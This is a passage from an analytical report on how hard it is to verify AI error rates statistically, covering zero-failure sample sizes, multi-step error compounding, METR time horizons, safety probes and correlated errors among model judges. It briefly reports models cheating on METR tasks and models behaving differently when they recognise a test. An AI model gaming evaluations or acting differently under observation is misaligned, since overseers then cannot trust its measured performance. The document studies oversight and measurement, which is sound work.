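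In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs. According to the technology outlet The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. To show that fewer than 5% of those are wrong, specialists would have to read about 59 of them, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. Checking the manuscripts with Lean proofs can't replace that sample, because a model is more likely to succeed in formalising a true result, so those manuscripts were probably more reliable to begin with.

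Software tests are a weaker automatic check because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check solutions, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A low error rate in programming or mathematics is therefore weak evidence about work that only people can grade.

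### Errors over many steps

Suppose the railway company lets the model handle whole complaints, each of which takes K steps, such as finding the booking, checking the timetable and calculating the refund. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, and any slip spoils the case, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − ε)^K

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
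|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Long cases make rare errors easier to find. If the model completes 30 cases of 100 steps each (3,000 steps in total) without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate per step is below 0.1%. The same 30 cases show only that fewer than 9.5% of cases fail. Showing that fewer than 1% of cases fail takes 299 cases without a failure, however many steps each one has.

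How much work the clerk saves depends on how she checks each case. If the final refund is enough to tell whether everything went right, 30 checks replace 3,000, but she saves no work if she has to retrace every step.

The calculation also assumes that every error changes the result. If only one error in five changes the refund, 30 clean cases support an upper limit of 0.5% on the error rate per step, instead of 0.1%. A company that cares only about refunds can ignore the hidden errors, but it should not rely on the 0.1% figure when giving the model another job. The steps of one case are also often related, like questions about the same passage, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 unrelated questions.

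### Wang's exponential cost

Wang reaches a much gloomier conclusion about systems with many steps, which is that the cost of verifying them grows exponentially with the number of steps. As elsewhere in his preprint, he means the cost of measuring calibration error. He treats each step as a function that passes a value on to the next. If a small change in a step's input can change its output by up to L times as much, a change at the start can grow at every step. For the calibration gap of the whole system, Wang derives

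L_sys ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K + 1

He then puts L_sys in place of L in his formula for the number of labels, m = Lε/δ³. If L = 2 at every step, a ten-step task needs 1,024 times as many labels as a single step with L = 1, and a twenty-step task needs over a million times as many. Compared with a single step that also has L = 2, the factor for ten steps is about 512.

The larger problem is that Wang claims a minimum cost from an inequality that gives only an upper limit on L_sys. Some steps may reduce differences instead of enlarging them, as he acknowledges in an appendix, and L_sys can then be far below the limit. His argument therefore shows only that the cost of a calibration test could grow this fast in a bad case.

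His measurements are inconclusive. He estimated L at 1.41 for Llama 3.1 405B alone and 3.05 when he fed its output into Qwen3-Next. But the 95% range for the lower figure is 1.13 to 3.02, and a chain of two models is too short to distinguish exponential from linear growth. In his simulations of one to five steps, the cost rose by a factor of about 1.73 per step, but they use artificial systems.

The company can estimate the error rate by drawing finished cases at random and counting the wrong refunds. The number of cases it needs depends only on how often they fail and on the tolerance. Wang also concludes that no number of labels is enough if a step looks something up or uses a tool, since a tiny change in the step's input can then change its output completely, but this can't be true of the error rate.

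If each step goes wrong 0.1% of the time, estimating the failure rate of ten-step cases to within half its value takes about 1,500 labeled cases, a tenth as many as for single steps. Longer cases therefore need fewer labels when the tolerance is proportional to the failure rate. They need more when the tolerance is fixed at one percentage point, about 380 for ten steps and 3,300 for a hundred, because the failure rate gets closer to 50%. At that fixed tolerance, the number never exceeds about 9,600, however many steps a case has.

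### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure performance on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts each model's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

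*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR measured how long tasks take people in its original study. METR paid people extra for speed or success, stopped them after eight hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The average leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, so a task that many people fail can look shorter than it is. For tasks longer than eight hours, METR needs another way to estimate the time.

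Long tasks are also scarce. In the set METR was using in mid-2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that completed all five would show, with 95% confidence, only that it succeeds on more than 55% of such tasks. To show a success rate above 80% with the same confidence, it would have to complete 14 in a row.

The definition of success can matter more than the number of tasks. METR used the same runs to estimate the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures rather than successes shortens the horizon. More runs would not remove a difference like that, because it comes from the labels.

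METR extended the test in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At 40 hours per task, having a person complete each of 299 such tasks once would take about six person-years, before anyone tested a model on them.

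Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where models complete far shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest. At an 80% success rate, he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks, because a computer must be able to judge the result. The comparison is rough because employees choose which tasks to give a model, while METR gives every model the same set. But it fits the evidence from software, where people rejected much of the work that passed automatic tests.

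#### From a 50% horizon to a low error rate

A success rate of 50% is far too low for handling refunds, so the company would want to know how long a task can be if the model must almost always succeed. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that would answer this. He assumed that an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

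P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for independent steps, with each minute as a step. It implies that the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant risk of failure throughout a task, predicts from this an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured only 27. Results from one AI system are not enough to refute Ord's model, particularly as estimates for the strongest systems have wide margins of error.

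Differences between tasks could explain this. Suppose that half the tasks suit the model and half do not, and that its chance of success halves with every 16 hours of work on the suitable tasks and with every hour on the others. Each kind follows Ord's rule exactly. Over all the tasks, the 50% horizon is about 3 hours and the 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, only 0.22 times as long. The model fails early on the unsuitable tasks, while its success on the suitable ones keeps the average near 50% for much longer.

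The choice of curve matters even more at low error rates. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model puts the longest task with a 99% success rate at about 4 minutes. An S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two measured horizons, puts it at about 7 seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations, so if the company needs a 1% error rate, it has to test the model on tasks of the length it plans to use. A zero-failure test requires 299 such tasks with reliable labels.

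## Whether larger models are easier or harder to check

Once the 299 long tasks are collected, someone or something has to judge each result, and that can get easier or harder as models grow. When the railway company moves to a larger ticket model, it may learn more from the model's internal activity, but a second model that marks the answers may miss more of the mistakes. Researchers have measured trends in both directions. They affect how reliable each check is, so they matter whether the company's tolerance is fixed or proportional to the error rate.

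### Reading a model's internal activity

Wu and Wei found that safety probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, work better on larger models. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. Three of their six tasks are to detect harmful requests that appear on their own, inside a jailbreak (text that pushes a model to comply), or hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. The other three are to tell true statements from false ones, detect when an assistant agrees with a false claim, and decide whether content breaks a given rule.

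Each dataset consists of pairs of statements that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a man is in the United States Army in the true statement and in the Marine Corps in the false one. On many public datasets, the wording alone reveals the label, and a probe scores almost perfectly with 32 labels, which leaves little improvement to measure.

Probe error, the share of random pairs that a probe ranks in the wrong order, equals 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is a standard measure of ranking. Guessing scores 0.5. The fall from 0.18 to 0.056 mentioned earlier was for true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, with a million labels for each probe. With N in billions, the fitted law is E(N) = 0.15·N^(−0.22). For a smaller number of labels, D, the law becomes

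E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · D₀/(D + D₀)

With no labels the error is 0.5, and as D grows it approaches E(N). D₀, the number of labels that takes the error halfway there, fell from 8,200 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. Wu and Wei summarise the fall as D₀ = 3,400/√N, which gives 4,800 and 400 for those two models, so the formula fits the trend only roughly.

The company would use these labels to train a probe and would need others to test it. Wu and Wei tested each probe on 36,000 separate examples. So the fall in D₀ reduces the number of labels needed to build a monitor, but not the number needed to verify an error rate.

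A ranking measure also doesn't give the share of false statements that a probe misses, because that share depends on the score at which the probe flags a statement. Suppose the probe's scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, and the company sets the threshold so that the probe wrongly flags 1% of true statements. A probe with a ranking error of 0.18 would then catch about 15% of false statements, and one with a ranking error of 0.056 would catch about 47%. But if only one statement in 1,000 is false, only about one in 22 of the second probe's flags would be correct.

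The false statements in these tests came from an altered database, not from the models. A larger model probably knows more of the facts, which would make false statements easier to tell from true ones. That may not hold for its own mistakes. If the ticket model has learned an out-of-date fare, its internal activity may look much the same as when it states a correct one. All 20 models were also base models, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

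The exponents differ about fourfold between model families, and each was fitted to only two to seven models. When Wu and Wei fitted the laws to at least three smaller models, the laws predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest fitted models. But 0.02 is more than a third of the error of the 72-billion-parameter model, the largest in the experiments.

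### When models check their own answers

A model can also verify its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit as the generation-verification gap, the increase in accuracy from keeping only the answers the model approves. In the paper's illustration, a model answers one question five times and is right three times, or 60%. It approves three of the answers, two of which are right, so accuracy rises to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

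A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which they calculate for each question and then average:

relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

In the example, the relative gap is 6.7/40, or 17%. Suppose the verifier keeps a share r of the right answers and catches a share s of the wrong ones. If errors are uncommon, filtering changes the error rate from ε to about ε(1 − s)/r, so the relative gap is about 1 − (1 − s)/r. When the verifier keeps nearly all the right answers, the relative gap is close to s, the share of errors it catches.

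Song and colleagues had base models from several families answer each question in GSM8K and in MATH, a harder problem set, 128 times. When a model reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of its training compute. The smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Other ways of scoring gave less regular results, and the plain gap showed no similar trend.

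Part of the rise may come from larger models having fewer questions for which all 128 answers are wrong. Even a perfect verifier can't raise the accuracy on such a question, so its gap is zero. Having fewer of these questions would raise the average gap even if checking didn't improve. The measure also gives the company little reassurance about mistakes that its model makes every time.

Song and colleagues then let models check each other. The table shows the gain in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K. The verifier rated each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct".

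| Model that answers | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

A larger verifier usually helps more, but the gain from the 72B verifier shrinks from 24.9 points to 2.4 as the answering model grows, partly because there are fewer mistakes to remove. The 0.5B verifier makes the 72B model's answers worse because it discards too many correct ones. A company that upgrades its ticket model but keeps its old verifier could therefore lose much of the benefit of checking.

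### Mistakes that are harder to spot

The shrinking gain doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are harder to detect or only fewer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model graded every model's answers without an answer key, on questions from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. To compare catch rates fairly, the study kept only questions that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and used one wrong answer from each model per question.

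Verifiers caught a much smaller share of stronger models' mistakes than of weaker models'. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, which may have widened the gap, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. One possible reason, based on case studies, is that weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger models tended to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution. Verifiers recognized right answers at a high rate, which was slightly higher for stronger models.

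A stronger model can therefore make fewer mistakes and still leave more of them unnoticed. If the verifier catches a share s of mistakes, the share of all answers that are wrong and get past it is

unnoticed error rate = ε(1 − s)

With the catch rates above, a weaker model with a 20% error rate would leave 6.4% of its answers wrong and unnoticed, while a stronger model with a 10% error rate would leave 8.3%. The stronger model would leave fewer unnoticed errors only if its error rate were less than about 39% of the weaker one's.

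As with human markers, lower catch rates also make a zero-failure test longer, even at a fixed tolerance. If the verifier never objects to a right answer, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 440 approved answers in a row for the weaker model and about 1,760 for the stronger one. The company must also know each catch rate, which it can learn only by having people label each model's answers.

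A better verifier helped on questions of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics questions, the average of the success rates for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for coin tosses. When stronger models wrote the answers, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier made little difference. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how well today's best models would verify answers.

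*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a newer test built from riddles in many languages, used two model judges, which were lenient on the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. An answer counted only if both judges accepted it, so these figures aren't comparable with the catch rates in mathematics. Each judge also rejected 25% to 29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one.

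Well-argued solutions can also make checking easier. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each question up to 200 times, score its own answers and choose the best. As the number of answers grew, the verifier had more wrong ones to reject, but it chose correctly more often on questions with at least one right answer. On one competition problem, only one of 200 answers was right, and 124 gave the same wrong number. The verifier scored the right answer at 98% and none of those 124 above 36%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to well-argued solutions, which are easier to confirm, and expect more capable models to write more of them.

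This is consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. A verifier that chooses among 200 answers needs to recognise one good solution, and it can compare the answers with each other. The ticket model gives each passenger one answer, and the verifier has to notice if that answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues also found that leading models of the time were poor verifiers without special prompting.

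Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes test samples less representative of ordinary use, whichever method of checking is used.

### Whether capable models make the same mistakes

A judge that works out its own answer will approve any mistake it shares with the model it is checking. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using two collections of published answers to multiple-choice questions. The first covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong options would match 13% and 33% of the time.

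The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. In the smaller collection, the fitted relationship implies that two models of average accuracy share a wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74% of the time. In the larger collection, the rise is only from about 40% to 45%. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

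Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

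Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests that Goel and colleagues used.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from other models. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%). As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show that similarity caused the higher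 scores.

#### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the collections that Kim and colleagues used. They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then measured how much more the models agreed than those estimates predicted. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

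But the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. OpenAI's models looked almost independent when Jo and colleagues analyzed them alone, and the correlation appeared only after they added other developers' models. If every model in a comparison has the same blind spot, the method classifies the affected questions as hard and shows no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues conclude that any measure of excess agreement depends on the analyst's choice of baseline and models.

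For the railway company, the reason for the overlap matters less, because a judge that fails on the same connections as the ticket model will miss those mistakes whether the connections are hard or both models learned the same error. But the company also needs to know how often the judge is wrong when the ticket model is wrong. Suppose the judge errs on 60% of the questions the ticket model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both err. It then approves 36% of the ticket model's mistakes. A better judge that errs on only 40% of those questions, but gives the same wrong answer in 74% of the cases where both err, approves about 30%, so checking can improve even when overlap rises.

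#### Newer judges

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 agreed with the recorded preference on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were right about 66% of the time. The three newer judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the correction used earlier for related prompts, three such judges count for 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent ones.

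Treating correlated votes as separate samples can make weak evidence look conclusive. In one comparison, Hossain and colleagues drew sets of 100 pairs and had ten open-model judges vote on each pair. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the sets when all 1,000 votes counted as separate samples, but in 52% when each pair counted as one sample.

Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the open models' mistakes, left the average correlation between the newer models almost unchanged at 0.47, a figure that also includes three Gemini judges. The correlation between a newer judge and an open one was only 0.07. On a second set, about safety, the correlation among the three newer judges was 0.60, but the Gemini judges' errors were about as correlated as the open models'.

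Wrong labels could produce much of this difference. If 5% of the recorded preferences were wrong and the three newer judges' real mistakes were independent, judges with 92% measured accuracy would show a correlation of 0.56, because they would all be marked wrong on the mislabeled items. The same labels would add only about 0.03 to the correlation between judges with 66% accuracy. They would also produce a correlation of about 0.1 between newer and open judges, slightly more than the measured 0.07, so wrong labels may explain part of the result but probably not all. Hossain and colleagues found little change when they flipped up to 10% of the labels, but they did this for the ten open-model judges, where wrong labels matter least.

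In a small exploratory study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested gave the same answer to one graduate-level science question, and that answer differed from the answer key. The models may have shared a mistake, or the question may have been faulty.

Other results from 2026 confirm that models' errors overlap, although they don't test whether the overlap grows with capability:

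- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families scored 72.0% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The best single judge scored 71.8%.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
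- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of this is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Why one exponent cannot describe these trends

| What changes as models grow | Checking gets | Measure | Range of models | Strength of evidence |
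|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes rank examples better (Wu and Wei) | Easier | 1 − AUROC | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Good for constructed pairs, untested on models' own mistakes |
| Probes need fewer training labels (Wu and Wei) | Easier | Labels to cover half the distance to the lowest error | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Clear direction, rough formula |
| Models filter their own answers better (Song and colleagues) | Easier | Relative generation-verification gap | About 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Moderate, for mathematics and some scoring methods |
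| A fixed verifier catches fewer mistakes (Zhou and colleagues) | Harder | Share of wrong answers rejected | 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o | Good for models of that period, with little evidence on newer verifiers |
| Models share more wrong answers (Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues) | Harder | Agreement on mistakes, or agreement beyond chance | Hundreds of models, some of unpublished size | Good for raw overlap, disputed once difficulty is included |
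| Better judges' errors are more correlated (Hossain and colleagues) | Harder | Correlation between errors | Open models up to 9 billion parameters, and six commercial models | Recent, but few judges and sensitive to wrong labels |

Only the two probe trends have exponents in model size. The relative gap grows with the logarithm of compute, and the share of mistakes that a verifier catches can't follow a power law indefinitely because it must stay between 0 and 100%. The studies of shared mistakes compare models by accuracy, which depends on the training recipe as well as size. Wang claims that capability and verifiability scale with the same exponent in opposite directions, but that claim is about the number of labels needed for a calibration test, which none of these trends measures.

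Whether larger models are easier or harder to check can also depend on what the company wants from the verifier. If the catch rate s falls from 68% towards zero as the ticket model grows, the factor (1 − s) rises from 0.32 to at most 1, which multiplies the unnoticed error rate by at most about 3.1. If the model's error rate falls with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.37, a model about 22 times as large fully offsets that increase. Beyond that size, passengers would receive fewer unnoticed mistakes than before, even if the verifier caught nothing.

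Showing that the error rate is below a fixed limit of 1% would become much harder over the same range. This requires about 3/(0.01·s) approved answers, where s is the catch rate, and that number grows without limit as s approaches zero. The test takes about 440 approved answers when the catch rate is 68% and about 30,000 when it is 1%.
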